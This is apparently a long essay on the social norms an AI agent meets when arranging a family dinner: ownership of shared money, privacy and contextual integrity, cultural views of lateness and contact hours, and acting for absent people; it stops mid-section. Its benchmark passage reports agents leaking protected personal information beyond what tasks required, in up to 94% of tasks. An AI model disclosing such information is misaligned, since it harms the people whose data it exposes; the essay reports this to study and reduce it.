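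The disagreements followed a pattern in which some people seemed to treat the characters' intentions as central to ownership, while others gave priority to physical possession. Suppose Ana leaves a coat at Ben's house, meaning to collect it, and Ben wears it all winter. Someone who focuses on intentions will say the coat is still Ana's, while someone who focuses on possession may think Ben has acquired at least some claim to it.

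A second group of 120 Americans did not notice these conflicts and overestimated how far others would agree. In two more experiments, with 130 people each, people's intuitions about who owned an object predicted whether they found it acceptable for a character to use, alter, control or destroy it, even when nobody had mentioned ownership. A user who is sure that "everyone would see it as mine" may therefore be describing only their own view of ownership, so an agent cannot treat the user's confidence as a measure of the acceptance rate. However, the participants judged brief events between strangers, and relatives may know each other's views better.

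### Lost wallets and the meaning of an email

Field experiments show what people do with property when its owner is away. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, post offices and similar places in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and held business cards with the owner's name and email address. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner.

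Employees reported about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with the equivalent of about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where some wallets held about $94, the rate rose to 72% for that amount. Neither economists nor the public had predicted this. The researchers attribute it to concern for the owner and to people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves, which grows with the sum at stake. The pattern held in nearly every country, but overall rates differed greatly, and China's was among the lowest.

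Yang and colleagues disputed what the Chinese figure meant. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement* (2023), they repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether staff had kept the wallets safe for the owner. The email rate was again low, but the recovery rate was much higher. They suggest that people in more collectivist cultures may prioritize guarding a wallet, and people in more individualist ones contacting its owner. In the original data, countries that scored higher on collectivism had lower email rates.

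Neither measure is perfect. A wallet in a drawer helps only an owner who comes back for it, and some staff may have left it there out of inertia. But the replication undermines any ranking of national honesty based on emails alone, because an employee who keeps the wallet safe and never writes has not taken anything. This objection applies less to the finding that larger sums drew more reports, since that finding compares people within the same country. An agent's developer could repeat the mistake behind the email measure by assuming that a respectful person always sends a message or that an owner's silence means indifference.

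### Accounts, credit and folders

None of these researchers studied payment accounts or shared drives, so any application of their findings to digital property is an inference. The safest inference is that a technical setting shows possession and little more. A saved card or an "edit" button shows what someone can do, but the person who set it up may have meant to allow all of that, or may have just clicked through a menu to share one file.

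Stored credit is a harder case. Suppose an aunt emails the user a restaurant voucher and says it is for the whole family. People who prioritise possession may consider it the user's because it is in the user's inbox, while those who go by the giver's intentions will probably say it belongs to the family. If the voucher is about to expire, someone might argue that whoever will use it has the best claim, much as the Achuar favoured the man who built on the land. That analogy is loose, because living on and maintaining a plot takes far more commitment than spending a voucher.

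Several people may have worked on the same file in a shared folder. *Who owns new creations* (Blazsek, Heintz and Kominsky) reports that starting a creation weighs more in judgements of ownership than completing it. By that standard, the grandmother who began the family's recipe file has a stronger claim than the grandson who finished it, though the software may show only his name as the last editor. The American experiments suggest that people who disagree about whose file it is will also disagree about who may rewrite or delete it. An agent asked to tidy the folder could easily destroy something that the user considered shared but a relative considered her own.

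### The deposit

Suppose the restaurant asks for €60, refundable until the day before the dinner. The user can pay from the shared account, and the agent knows that both cousins put money into it, but these facts don't establish who owns the money. The user might own half the balance, or the cousins might own all of it together, and the evidence from Ecuador and the United States gives no general rule for choosing. Records of earlier payments would help more. If the cousin has seen the user pay for several family meals from the account and never objected, the cousin has probably given silent permission for another. A single payment for electricity would be much weaker evidence, because it served a different purpose.

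The refund affects how serious a mistake would be. In *Children consider costs to owners when reasoning about ownership transgressions*, 72 children and 72 adults judged stories in which someone used another person's property without permission. Both groups found this less acceptable when the consequences for the owner were severe than when they were minor. We can reasonably infer that a refundable €60 would annoy most cousins less than a payment that left them unable to cover the rent. A small loss makes the act easier to forgive, but the act is still done without permission.

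If the user also has their own account, the agent can avoid the dispute by paying from that one. People who judge ownership by intentions, possession or contribution would all regard that money as the user's, so the agent only has to decide how much of it the task calls for. If only the shared account has enough money, the user's assurance that the cousin won't mind counts for something, but probably less than the user thinks. Like the Americans who overestimated agreement about ownership, the user is confident without having checked.

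## Privacy and who may be told what

Once the restaurant knows that the relative has diabetes, nobody can undo the disclosure, whereas the user can repay a cousin. Norms about property don't cover the disclosure because it takes nothing the relative owns. Whether the message wrongs the relative depends partly on what privacy is.

Scholars have defined privacy as control, as secrecy and as appropriate flow. IAPP's *Paradigms of privacy*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes the two older ideas. Alan Westin wrote in 1967 that privacy was people's ability to choose freely when, and how far, to expose their private information. In 1980 the law professor Ruth Gavison equated it with elements of secrecy, anonymity and solitude. Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 that people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of its context, a theory she calls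 contextual integrity. The definitions give different verdicts on simple cases:

| | Privacy as control | Privacy as secrecy | Privacy as appropriate flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relative tells the whole table about the diabetes | kept | reduced | kept |
| The relative faints, and a guest tells the ambulance crew | lost | reduced | kept |
| The relative ticks a box, unread, that lets a booking site sell the diagnosis to an insurer | kept, at least on paper | reduced | probably lost |

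An agent built to protect secrecy would never mention the diabetes to anyone, and one built to protect control would wait for the relative to decide. Under contextual integrity, the agent has to know what people expect, because, as *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) explains, neither silence nor consent settles the matter.

### Five parts of a message

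In contextual integrity, a privacy norm has five parameters. For the diabetes message they are:

- the sender, which is the agent writing for the user
- the recipient, which is the restaurant
- the subject, who is the relative
- the type of information, which is a diagnosis
- the condition of transmission, such as "in confidence" or "only so that the kitchen can adapt the meal".

Suppose an agent booking a table tells the restaurant that one of the guests, a relative of the user, has diabetes. Whether this is acceptable can depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what it reveals and how it may be used. Hardly anyone would object if the relative phoned the restaurant instead. If the agent sends the same message to the other guests, the relative may object, because someone who is happy for a waiter to know may not want a brother-in-law to know. If the diabetes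 is the user's own, the user may mention it to whomever they like. The agent could also send a dietary request instead of a diagnosis, by saying that one guest avoids sugar. It can also matter whether the restaurant uses the message for one evening or saves it in a customer profile.

A vaguer message protects the relative less than it seems to, because the restaurant can still guess what it leaves out. *InferPriv* (2026) tests assistants that answer messages using a user's stored personal details. It applies a strict standard, counting a reply as a violation if an honest but curious recipient could infer a sensitive fact from it, even if the reply never states that fact. A request to keep insulin in the fridge suggests diabetes much more strongly than a request for a sugar-free dessert, which has many other possible explanations.

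An agent can learn from the theory what to look for, but it has to get the norms elsewhere, and there may not be any. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) concedes that norms don't govern every possible flow of information, so there may be no definite answer about whether a flow is appropriate. People may also place the same message in different contexts. The user may see the diabetes message as hospitality, while the relative sees it as medical information. In the survey behind *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants decided whether a person in a given country should follow local expectations or personal preference. They tended to favour local expectations about food and hospitality, but scenarios about privacy and helping were more contested, and the diabetes message belongs to both groups.

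### Is privacy universal?

Irwin Altman argued in 1977 that people in all cultures regulate others' access to themselves, but in ways particular to each culture. He examined ethnographic accounts of societies that seemed to have a great deal of privacy or almost none, and of relationships such as those between parents and children, in-laws, and spouses. He was right to examine the apparent extremes, since a society that did nothing to limit access would disprove his thesis. But the thesis is still hard to disprove, because a determined reader can interpret almost any silence or avoidance as a way of regulating access.

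Later surveys mostly cover people with internet access in large or rich economies, so they are better evidence that norms differ than that the underlying process is universal. They do count against the popular belief that Chinese citizens are an exception who don't care about data privacy. MERICS's *Covid-19 contact tracing apps*, from a German institute that studies China, discusses a June 2020 survey in which worries about privacy violations mattered to people in China, Germany and the United States.

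*Privacy across the boundary* (2026) describes the regulation of privacy boundaries as rooted in cultural norms rather than universal. Altman also thought that culture shapes how people draw boundaries, so the paper may contradict him less than it appears to. Its remarks about particular cultures are hypotheses rather than findings.

If Altman is right, an agent should not assume it may share information just because it sees no familiar barrier. One family may say "please keep this to yourselves", while another changes the subject whenever illness comes up. An agent that searched the user's messages for an explicit request for privacy would find one only from the first family.

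### Comparing countries one flow at a time

The most useful surveys describe a specific flow of information in a short scenario and ask whether it is acceptable. In *Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction* (2017), Li, Kobsa and colleagues asked 9,625 adults in Australia, Britain, Canada, China, Germany, India, Sweden and the United States about such scenarios. Each person judged six of 192 scenarios in which an organisation collected or used their data. The researchers then estimated how the effect of each scenario detail on these judgments varied with a country's score for individualism, the degree to which a society expects people to look after only themselves and their immediate families.

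The table gives some of their odds ratios. The odds of acceptance are the number of people who accept a flow divided by the number who refuse it, and a ratio below 1 means people accept the flow less readily than the one it is compared with.

| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| My employer, compared with a company offering free services | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| The government, compared with the same company | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
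| A foreign company, compared with the same company | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Using data to make decisions for me autonomously, compared with using it "as I agreed" | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The last row, on autonomous decisions, is the closest to what an agent does. If half the people in each country accepted a use they had agreed to, these ratios imply that 10% of Americans and 33% of Chinese people would accept autonomous decisions. But people answered before 2017, when few of them are likely to have imagined software that books dinners. Each country's figures are also derived from its individualism score, and with only eight countries, anything else that varies with individualism could explain the pattern.

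Knowing a person's country also did little to help predict their individual answers. The best simple model, which used the person's demographics and attitudes and the details of the scenario, predicted 76.2% of answers correctly. Adding the person's country raised this to 76.4%, and adding cultural scores raised it to 76.8%. A model that used only demographics reached 74.5%, apparently by always guessing the more common answer, so none of these models was much good at predicting who would object.

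In *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, Gerdon (2024) varied the type of data, the recipient and the conditions of use across 33 vignettes. Samples from Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom (1,682 people in December 2022 and 1,795 in May 2023) rated how appropriate each use was on a seven-point scale. In one vignette, university researchers could use patient records without names or addresses to study diseases, but only if the patient agreed.

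The type of data made the largest difference, and people accepted the use of health data most readily overall. This suggests that health information is not always the most sensitive kind, and it fits contextual integrity, because studying diseases is a purpose people associate with health records. A restaurant's kitchen is a very different recipient of health information. Germans were less accepting of public agencies than the other two groups, though the gap was smaller for health data. British participants were the most accepting overall, despite having the highest individualism score, and people in more individualist countries did not consistently want more control. Gerdon used paid volunteers from an online panel, so the effects of changing a vignette are more trustworthy than the countries' average ratings.

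Attitudes to the state differ more sharply in the pandemic surveys. In the June 2020 survey of about 2,100 to 2,200 people per country, 80% of Chinese participants accepted contact-tracing apps, compared with 41% of Germans and 39% of Americans, according to MERICS. The Chinese participants distrusted technology companies but more readily accepted the government's use of such tools. The reverse appeared to hold in Germany and the United States. *Apps Against the Spread* (Utz, Becker and colleagues, 2020) used vignettes based on contextual integrity with about 1,000 people in each of the same countries, and the Chinese participants were again the most willing to use the apps. Both surveys asked about an emergency, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary times.

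*Investigating Cultural Differences in Employee Privacy Perceptions* (Kolarik, 2025) is the newest comparison of attitudes to privacy from employers. People in the United Kingdom, France and Japan chose between two job offers that differed only in whether monitoring at work was mandatory or optional. A country's individualism predicted a preference for optional monitoring, but its acceptance of unequal power did not. Three countries are too few, however, to separate the effects of these two cultural traits from those of other differences between the countries.

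Attitudes to sharing personal data sometimes differ little between countries. *Does Travel Stage Matter?* (2026) compares how European and South African holidaymakers feel about sharing many types of data, from names to bank details, for three purposes. Most of the differences between the two groups were small enough to be due to chance.

An agent could learn from these studies that it matters who receives the information, and that the recipient's effect differs between countries. It could not learn how much people in a country value privacy in general, because the same people can trust the state and distrust companies. The studies also concern organisations that collect data, whereas in the diabetes message a person tells a small business about a relative.

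### What people say and what they share

People who say they value privacy often disclose a great deal, which researchers call the privacy paradox. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) reports two explanations from earlier research: people may not realise what they are sharing, or they may want what they get in return. People also often deliberately choose a middle ground, sharing as much as they find acceptable.

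Some of the privacy paradox comes from comparing people's answers to a general question with a specific act. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 300 American ChatGPT users rated how appropriate it would be to share chat histories in various ways. According to the summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), their general attitudes to privacy only weakly predicted their ratings, while the recipient and purpose mattered a great deal. Consent and anonymity made sharing more acceptable but did not fully make up for a sensitive combination of recipient and purpose. This is evidence, at least for these users, against treating privacy only as control over one's information.

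Someone who cares deeply about privacy can tell a waiter about their diabetes without being inconsistent, because they think the waiter ought to know. But general attitudes also matter. In Gerdon's experiment, people with greater privacy concerns accepted less sharing even after the analysis accounted for the details of the vignettes.

An agent that learned only from past behaviour would mistake what people put up with for what they approve of. Someone who accepts every cookie banner may be in a hurry. Even if the agent understood the user's own habits well, it could infer little from them about what the relative would accept.

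### Information about several people

Information is often about more than one person, a problem known as interdependent privacy. A message about a relative's inherited illness also reveals something about the relative's children. An agent that gives a booking service the guests' phone numbers is sharing numbers the guests gave to the user. A photograph of last year's dinner shows everyone who was there.

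Agents constantly encounter information about people other than their users. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, notes that mailboxes and personal histories contain information about the people the user corresponds with. Meeting assistants record everyone present, and wearable devices can pick up strangers' speech. These people have not agreed to any of this and may not know an agent is involved.

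People in different countries seem to agree about photographs. Li, Kobsa and colleagues found that participants in all eight countries they studied disliked the idea of someone they knew giving an organisation a photo or video of them. The odds of accepting this were about 45% lower than for a picture taken at home, and the figure was almost the same in the United States and China. An agent that doesn't pass on pictures of other people would probably offend few people in any of these countries.

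Consent is harder to get from a group. Requiring everyone in a group photograph to agree would let one guest stop the user from sending it to the host, while accepting any one person's agreement would let the least careful guest decide for everyone. Asking can also disclose information, since an agent that asks the cousin whether the restaurant may know about the diabetes has told the cousin about it. In some families, relatives expect to decide for someone who is ill, which is a matter of authority as well as privacy.

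The agent's own records can also be a privacy problem. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of thirty experts, who pointed out that logs kept to trace an agent's mistakes can become a form of surveillance. If the agent's log includes the diabetes message, the diagnosis is stored in one more place, and the relative doesn't know about either copy.

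### What agents disclose in tests

Recent tests suggest that agents often pass on information a task doesn't require, even when nobody is trying to trick them. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents, each a model plus the software that runs it, on 936 tasks in simulated applications such as email, calendars and WhatsApp. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sends the hiring manager details from a background check.

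All 12 agents completed over 93% of the tasks, but they also leaked protected information. On a single attempt, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. Claude Opus 5's rate was 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, so the software mattered too. On average, agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences and 76.5% of the booking details they were supposed to protect, but only 17.1% of credit card details. They also broke rules on medical information less often than broad rules on personal data. On this evidence, an agent arranging the dinner would be more careful with the relative's diagnosis than with where the guests are staying.

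These rates overstate how often agents leak in everyday use. Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a "self-contained" briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The comparisons between agents are more informative than the rates themselves.

Tests on other tasks also found frequent leaks. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) found that 12 of 15 agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios. In the workplace scenarios of *CI-Work* (2026), models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more (correlation 0.40), so an agent could get a low leak rate partly by being less helpful.

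Privacy is also harder to protect in groups. *MuPPET* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small older model, leaked private information in 45.7% of one-to-one conversations and 57.1% of comparable group conversations. *PiSAs* (2026) reports that when several people shared an agent, even the most advanced models did not reliably restrict information to the users entitled to it. A family that plans the dinner with a shared agent in a group chat would run both risks.

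The tests also depend on somebody's idea of what is appropriate. Guo and colleagues drew their rules from seven American and European laws. They had a language model judge each item as three imaginary people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one unconcerned, and kept only the items on which all three agreed. This removes many doubtful cases, but three roles played by one model may agree where real people would not. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (2025) took its human judgements from five raters based in the United States, who followed American norms. *MPCI-Bench* (2026), a test that includes images, acknowledges that it does not fully capture how expectations differ between cultures. An agent could therefore do well on all these tests and still misjudge what a family elsewhere expects.

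### An agent that learns a person's rules

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) argues that agents relying on general norms alone will make poor personal decisions, because those norms leave out what a particular person wants. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, 2026) built SocialBot, a program that learns people's rules from what they say and updates them as they change their minds. In their example, a woman called Karli first says, "Do not share my medical records," but after she marries, she lets the agent tell her husband about her prescriptions.

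SocialBot shares nothing about a person without that person's permission. When someone's statements conflict, it applies these rules:

- A narrow permission creates an exception to an earlier, broader ban, so Karli's husband may hear about the prescriptions but nothing else.
- A broad ban cancels an earlier, narrower permission.
- A narrow ban limits a broader permission, whichever came first.
- If a permission and a ban only partly overlap, the ban wins where they do. If Karli allows sharing her records but also says not to upset her husband, the agent may share them unless doing so would upset him.

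SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues that the researchers wrote to cover these conflicts. This shows that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules capture what people mean. Olson and colleagues point out that Karli might be happy for her mother to know about her prescriptions but never have said so. They also tested only one action, sharing preferences such as a liking for juice. A refusal can also reveal that SocialBot has information, because it answers "I don't know" when it has none and "Sorry I can't say" when it has some that it may not share.

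SocialBot checks the wishes of the person the information is about rather than those of the person asking. In the dinner example, that person is the relative, who has never spoken to the agent. A version of SocialBot that handled health information would therefore say nothing to the restaurant, and the kitchen might serve a dessert that the relative can't eat. If the relative had given permission, SocialBot could send the message, but information about several people would still be a problem because it follows one person's norms at a time and cannot weigh them against another's. If two sisters had the same inherited illness, and one talked about it freely while the other wanted nobody to know, SocialBot would have no way to choose between their wishes.

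## Time, lateness and interruption

A message that reveals nothing private can still arrive at a bad time. For the dinner, the agent has to choose when to write to the guests, how soon to expect answers, what arrival time to give them and how long the restaurant should hold the table. These choices involve four things that people easily confuse. Punctuality is how closely people keep to an agreed time. Pace is how fast they do things such as walking or serving a customer. Contact hours are the times when others may reach them. The value of waiting is how much they mind waiting and for whom they will do it. Someone can walk fast, arrive late, ignore the phone after six and wait patiently for a grandmother, so an agent that knows one of these facts should not infer the others from it.

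### Clock time and event time

Psychologists often distinguish cultures that follow clock time from those that follow event time. Jeanette Bicknell explains in the science magazine Nautilus that people on clock time begin and end things at set hours, while people on event time begin when everyone relevant has arrived and end when the occasion comes to a natural end. She places the industrialised world on clock time and most of South America, Africa and South Asia on event time. She also tells of an exchange student from Burkina Faso who asked the psychologist Robert Levine how anyone could "waste" time, since a person who isn't doing one thing is doing something else.

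In 1959, the anthropologist Edward Hall drew a related distinction between monochronic cultures, where people do one thing at a time, and polychronic cultures, where they do several at once. According to König and Waller (2010), in *Time for Reflection*, Hall later described polychronic people as also more interested in relationships, less bound by formal time limits and easier to interrupt. König and Waller argue that researchers should test whether these traits go together instead of assuming it. An agent that accepted Hall's whole description might see that a guest likes to do several things at once and wrongly conclude that the guest welcomes interruptions.

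The evidence that cultures differ in how much people like doing several things at once is thin. Of the seven comparisons that König and Waller list, five found no difference, including one that covered small business owners in seven countries. The other two found differences between Americans and Japanese students, and between Americans and Chinese people. König and Waller knew of no published study that had checked whether people in different cultures understood the questionnaires in the same way, so the five negative results are not conclusive either. König and Waller suggest that a person's job and personality may predict this preference better than culture does.

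The distinction between clock time and event time has a similar problem. In *Too Late?*, van Eerde and Azar (2020) compared lateness in three countries. They assigned each group to clock time or event time based on factors such as national development, religion and ancestry. They did not measure which one the participants actually lived by, and they list this among the study's limitations.

### The pace of life in 31 countries

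The best-known data on time and culture come from the street. Levine and Norenzayan (1999), in *The Pace of Life in 31 Countries*, report three measurements that their team took between 1992 and 1995, usually in each country's largest city or a rival to it:

- how long people walking alone took to cover 60 feet (about 18 metres) of an uncrowded downtown pavement, usually for 35 men and 35 women
- how long postal clerks took to sell one stamp and give change, after the customer handed over a written note
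- how far the clocks in 15 banks differed from the telephone company's time.

Switzerland had the fastest overall pace, followed by Ireland, Germany and Japan. Mexico had the slowest, just behind Indonesia and Brazil. Pedestrians took 11.1 seconds in Dublin and 16.8 in Rio de Janeiro, and clerks took 13 seconds in Frankfurt and 70 in Mexico City. Bank clocks were off by an average of 19 seconds in Switzerland and three and a half minutes in El Salvador.

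Faster places were richer (the correlation with GDP per person was 0.74), more individualistic (0.59) and colder (0.58). When Levine and Norenzayan entered wealth, individualism and climate into one statistical model, only wealth still clearly predicted overall pace. But wealth and individualism correlated at 0.82, and a few dozen countries are too few to separate them well.

The three measures did not agree closely. Walking speed and clock accuracy correlated at only 0.25. Romania ranked 30th for walking speed and 29th for postal service, yet its bank clocks were the fifth most accurate. New Yorkers walked sixth fastest, but their postal clerks ranked 23rd. Clerks in Rome were quick once a customer reached the counter, but the measure left out the queue, a common source of complaint in Italy. An agent that used these figures to plan an errand there would allow 23 seconds to buy the stamp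 and no time for the queue. Levine and Norenzayan warn against drawing conclusions about any single city or country.

Richard Wiseman timed pedestrians again in 2006. Van Eerde and Azar compared his results with the United Nations' index of human development and found that people in more developed countries again walked faster (correlation 0.57). City rankings were much less stable. Singapore rose from 25th in the 1990s to first in Wiseman's data, and Guangzhou rose from 24th to fourth. People in these cities may have started walking faster, but a sample of about 70 pedestrians can also give a misleading rank.

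It isn't clear that life is speeding up in general. BBC Science Focus' *We're walking much faster than 40 years ago* reports that average walking speed in films of the same public places in American cities rose from 1.25 metres per second around 1980 to 1.41 around 2010. However, Brad Aeon found that Americans slept more and switched between activities less in 2019 than in 2003, and that the share who always felt rushed fell from 31% in 2004 to 22% in 2016. People can walk faster and feel less hurried, so walking speed is a poor guide to whether they would mind a reminder.

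### How late is late

White, Valk and Dialmy asked students in the United States, Estonia and Morocco about lateness, which none of the three street measures recorded, in a 2011 study. According to Nautilus, a student meeting a teacher became inappropriately late after 11 minutes in the United States, 14 in Estonia and 18 in Morocco. The Americans and Estonians tended to answer in multiples of five minutes, and the Moroccans in quarter-hours.

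The type of event mattered more than the country. When the same students judged how early would be too early for a friend invited to lunch, the Americans put the limit at 45 minutes before the agreed time, the Estonians at an hour and the Moroccans at an hour and a half. The Americans and Moroccans therefore differed by seven minutes on the late student and by 45 minutes on the early friend. An agent that learned how punctual people are at the office would know little about when they arrive for lunch.

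Van Eerde and Azar asked similar questions of about 80 people from each of the Netherlands, South Africa and Pakistan. The table gives the average number of minutes after which they considered the first person inappropriately late.

| | Dutch | South African | Pakistani |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student meeting a teacher | 9.5 | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| A teacher meeting a student | 8.6 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| A government worker meeting an official | 9.7 | 11.2 | 19.4 |
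| An official meeting a government worker | 9.6 | 12.7 | 26.4 |

The Pakistani participants allowed the official seven minutes more than the worker, the South Africans allowed 1.5 minutes more, and the Dutch allowed both the same time. No group distinguished between teachers and students, although in a 1980 study both students and professors said they would wait longer for a professor. If rank has a similar effect in families, guests might forgive a grandmother for a delay they would hold against a nephew, but neither survey covered relatives.

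People within each group also disagreed. The standard deviation of the Pakistani answers about the official was 29.8 minutes, larger than the average, so some participants must have allowed close to an hour or more while many allowed far less. The researchers found participants through personal networks, and most were young and well educated. About 85% of the South Africans described themselves as white. The averages are therefore weak evidence about Pakistan or South Africa as a whole.

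The Pakistani participants were stricter than the others in one case. Van Eerde and Azar described someone who arrives exactly at the scheduled start and finds the group already working, with other members still missing. Of the Pakistani participants, 55% called this person late, compared with 29% of the South Africans and 22% of the Dutch. When participants explained in their own words why someone had been late, the most frequent word in the Dutch answers was "agreed". The list of common words in the Pakistani answers included "traffic" but not "agreed". Some people may see lateness as breaking an agreement, and others as the result of circumstances such as traffic.

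Dinners and parties have their own rules about lateness, though the evidence here is anecdotal. An American teacher who moved to Valencia told Isla Public Media (2023) that a guest invited for eight could turn up at ten without a problem. IndustryWeek's *The Relativity of Time*, an etiquette column, advises that arriving on time for a party in Mexico City is rude because the hosts will probably not be ready. Residents may dislike such customs. The University of Arkansas' *Policies to Address Tardiness Will Not Work, Study Suggests* reports that Peru and Ecuador both ran national campaigns against lateness after some estimates put its cost as high as 4% of the economy.

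The guests and the restaurant may understand eight o'clock differently, even within one city, and the agent has to reconcile the two. If the restaurant gives away a table after fifteen minutes, the agent should tell the guests, because "8 p.m." may mean something looser to them. It should also allow spare time when it books transport. If an aunt's train is due at 7:40 and the taxi takes fifteen minutes, the plan works only if nothing goes wrong. The user may regard that as efficient, but a delay would leave the aunt rushing and the other guests waiting.

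### Hours when people may be left alone

Some norms about time are legal duties. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees workers daily and weekly rest. In 2016 France became the first country to pass a law on the right to disconnect from work, according to Social Europe's *Calling time on 24/7 work connectivity*, and an Italian draft law proposed at least twelve uninterrupted hours of rest after the working day. The Star's *Australia gave people a right to log off, and bosses are unhappy* (2024) reports that more than a dozen countries had rules of this kind by September 2024. It also cites a poll in which almost 60% of Australian voters supported such a right, so a large minority did not.

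Australia's law took effect on 26 August 2024 and reached small businesses a year later. It lets employees refuse to read or answer contact from their employer, unless the refusal is unreasonable, but it does not forbid the employer to call at night. The right also covers work-related contact from other people (Michigan Public, 2024). On its face, the law would let an Australian restaurant manager at home ignore an agent's midnight question about the table. The guests have no such right under it, because a family dinner is not their work. Baker McKenzie's *Australia* (2025), a law firm's review, concluded that the law had had little effect after a year.

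A right to ignore messages leaves the work of managing them to the recipient. Stöhr (2026), in *Work and Non-Work, Today*, argues for banning employers from making contact outside working hours, with exceptions for emergencies. The usual objection is that a manager who thinks of something at eleven at night may forget it by morning. This objection hardly applies to an agent, which can write the message at eleven and send it at nine the next morning. Volkswagen and Daimler already have systems that hold back employees' email outside standard hours.

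German courts have disagreed about how much a single work message intrudes on free time. In a case about an emergency paramedic, the employer could settle the details of a shift by text message the day before. A regional court held in 2022 that employees need not read such a message in their free time. The Federal Labour Court disagreed in 2023, reasoning that employees who know to expect the message can choose when to read it and that reading it takes very little time. Stöhr objects that any message from work can cause a moment of anxiety and so spoil some of the employee's rest. His objection also applies to messages from AI agents, because a phone that buzzes at half past ten at night can wake a child or make a guest think there has been an accident, even if the message takes five seconds to read.

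For the dinner, the agent should therefore go by the guests' local time and normally wait until morning. It also has to consider the day of the week. A guest who keeps the Sabbath may not look at a phone from Friday evening until Saturday night, so a Saturday noon deadline would unintentionally exclude that guest. If the restaurant will release the table at midnight, the agent has a better reason to write late, though it could first ask the restaurant for a few more hours.

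### Cheap messages and other people's attention

These studies all concern people dealing with other people, and the laws chiefly concern employers, so neither shows how people react when an AI agent writes to them. The people in the studies also had to make some effort to contact someone, and an agent removes most of that effort. A user who had to phone twenty restaurants would probably stop after three or four, but an agent can write to all twenty in seconds. If each restaurant spends three minutes on a reply, the user gets one table and the other nineteen restaurants lose 57 minutes between them. If a hundred diners' agents do the same, restaurants have to answer 2,000 enquiries to fill a hundred tables.

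Suppose an agent asks twelve guests to confirm and then reminds everyone twice. That makes 36 messages, or 36 minutes of the guests' time at a minute each. If ten guests answer the first message and the agent sends both reminders only to the other two, the total falls to 16. The choice of channel can matter more than the number of reminders. In a group chat, one question produces 12 notifications, and if every guest replies there, each reply reaches the other 11, so the guests' phones buzz 144 times over one question. Interruptions also disrupt people beyond the time they take to read, and office workers already face many of them. König and Waller cite research from 2005 in which people averaged only 11 minutes on an activity before something interrupted them.

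OpenAI's Model Spec counts time spent as a side effect, but an agent that tracked only the user's time would record a saving even when it took up other people's time. It could instead estimate the minutes it asks of everyone and compare them with what the user gains. It should not weight those minutes by wages, because that would treat a waiter's time as less valuable than a banker's.

An agent's deadlines also impose on other people. "Please reply by six" is reasonable if the restaurant needs a number by seven, and the agent can give that reason. If it sets the deadline only to finish its task sooner, it rushes the guests needlessly. Wording matters too. Van Eerde and Azar cite research in which professionals from clock-time cultures preferred prompt, precise emails about the task, while those from event-time cultures preferred more formal and personal ones. They also point out that "Insha'Allah"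 ("if God wills") can mean yes, no or anything in between. An agent that gets this reply to an invitation doesn't yet know whether to order the extra chair, and a third reminder may only embarrass a guest who was trying to decline politely.

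## Acting for someone who has not asked

Instead of sending a third reminder, the agent could answer the invitation itself and tell the restaurant that the silent guest is coming. The user might call this helping the guest, but people use that word for at least five different acts:

- Helping someone means doing something useful for them while leaving their choices to them.
- Advising someone means telling them what they ought to do.
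- Deciding for someone means making a choice that would otherwise be theirs.
- Speaking for someone means telling other people what that person thinks or wants.
- Representing someone means making a commitment in their name that other people may hold them to.

The clearest authority for acting on someone's behalf is their request. A role can also carry authority, as a parent's or legal guardian's does. A relationship may let people step in for each other without a formal role. Need can justify acting when someone can't act for themselves and a delay would harm them. Presumed consent, a well-founded belief that the person would agree if asked, can also justify acting.

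| | What it would mean for the silent guest | What could authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | sending directions to the restaurant | a request, a visible need or a relationship |
| Advising | telling the guest that an absence would hurt the grandmother | a request, a role such as a doctor's, or in some families a relationship |
| Deciding for | choosing the guest's main course | a role, need, or a relationship in which the guest welcomes this |
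| Speaking for | telling the host that the guest would love to come | a request, or presumed consent if the guest has told everyone so |
| Representing | accepting the invitation | a request or a legal role, or need in an emergency |

The agent has a request from the user but none from the guest, and only the user has a relationship with the guest. A guest who would let a sister accept for them might still object if the sister's software did so. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, discusses a similar problem in which robots pass tasks to other robots, and each handover can stretch what a person originally agreed to. Haklidir proposes that permission should not pass to another machine unless the person has explicitly allowed it. Under that rule, if the guest told the user years ago to "just put me down for family things", that permission would not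 extend to the agent.

### When a mother chooses

In *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, Iyengar and Lepper (1999) used two studies of American children to challenge many psychologists' assumption that people are more motivated when they choose for themselves. In the better-known study, described in Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*, Asian American and Anglo-American children aged seven to nine worked on a learning activity. Some chose the activity themselves, some did one their mothers had supposedly picked, and the rest did one the experimenter had picked.

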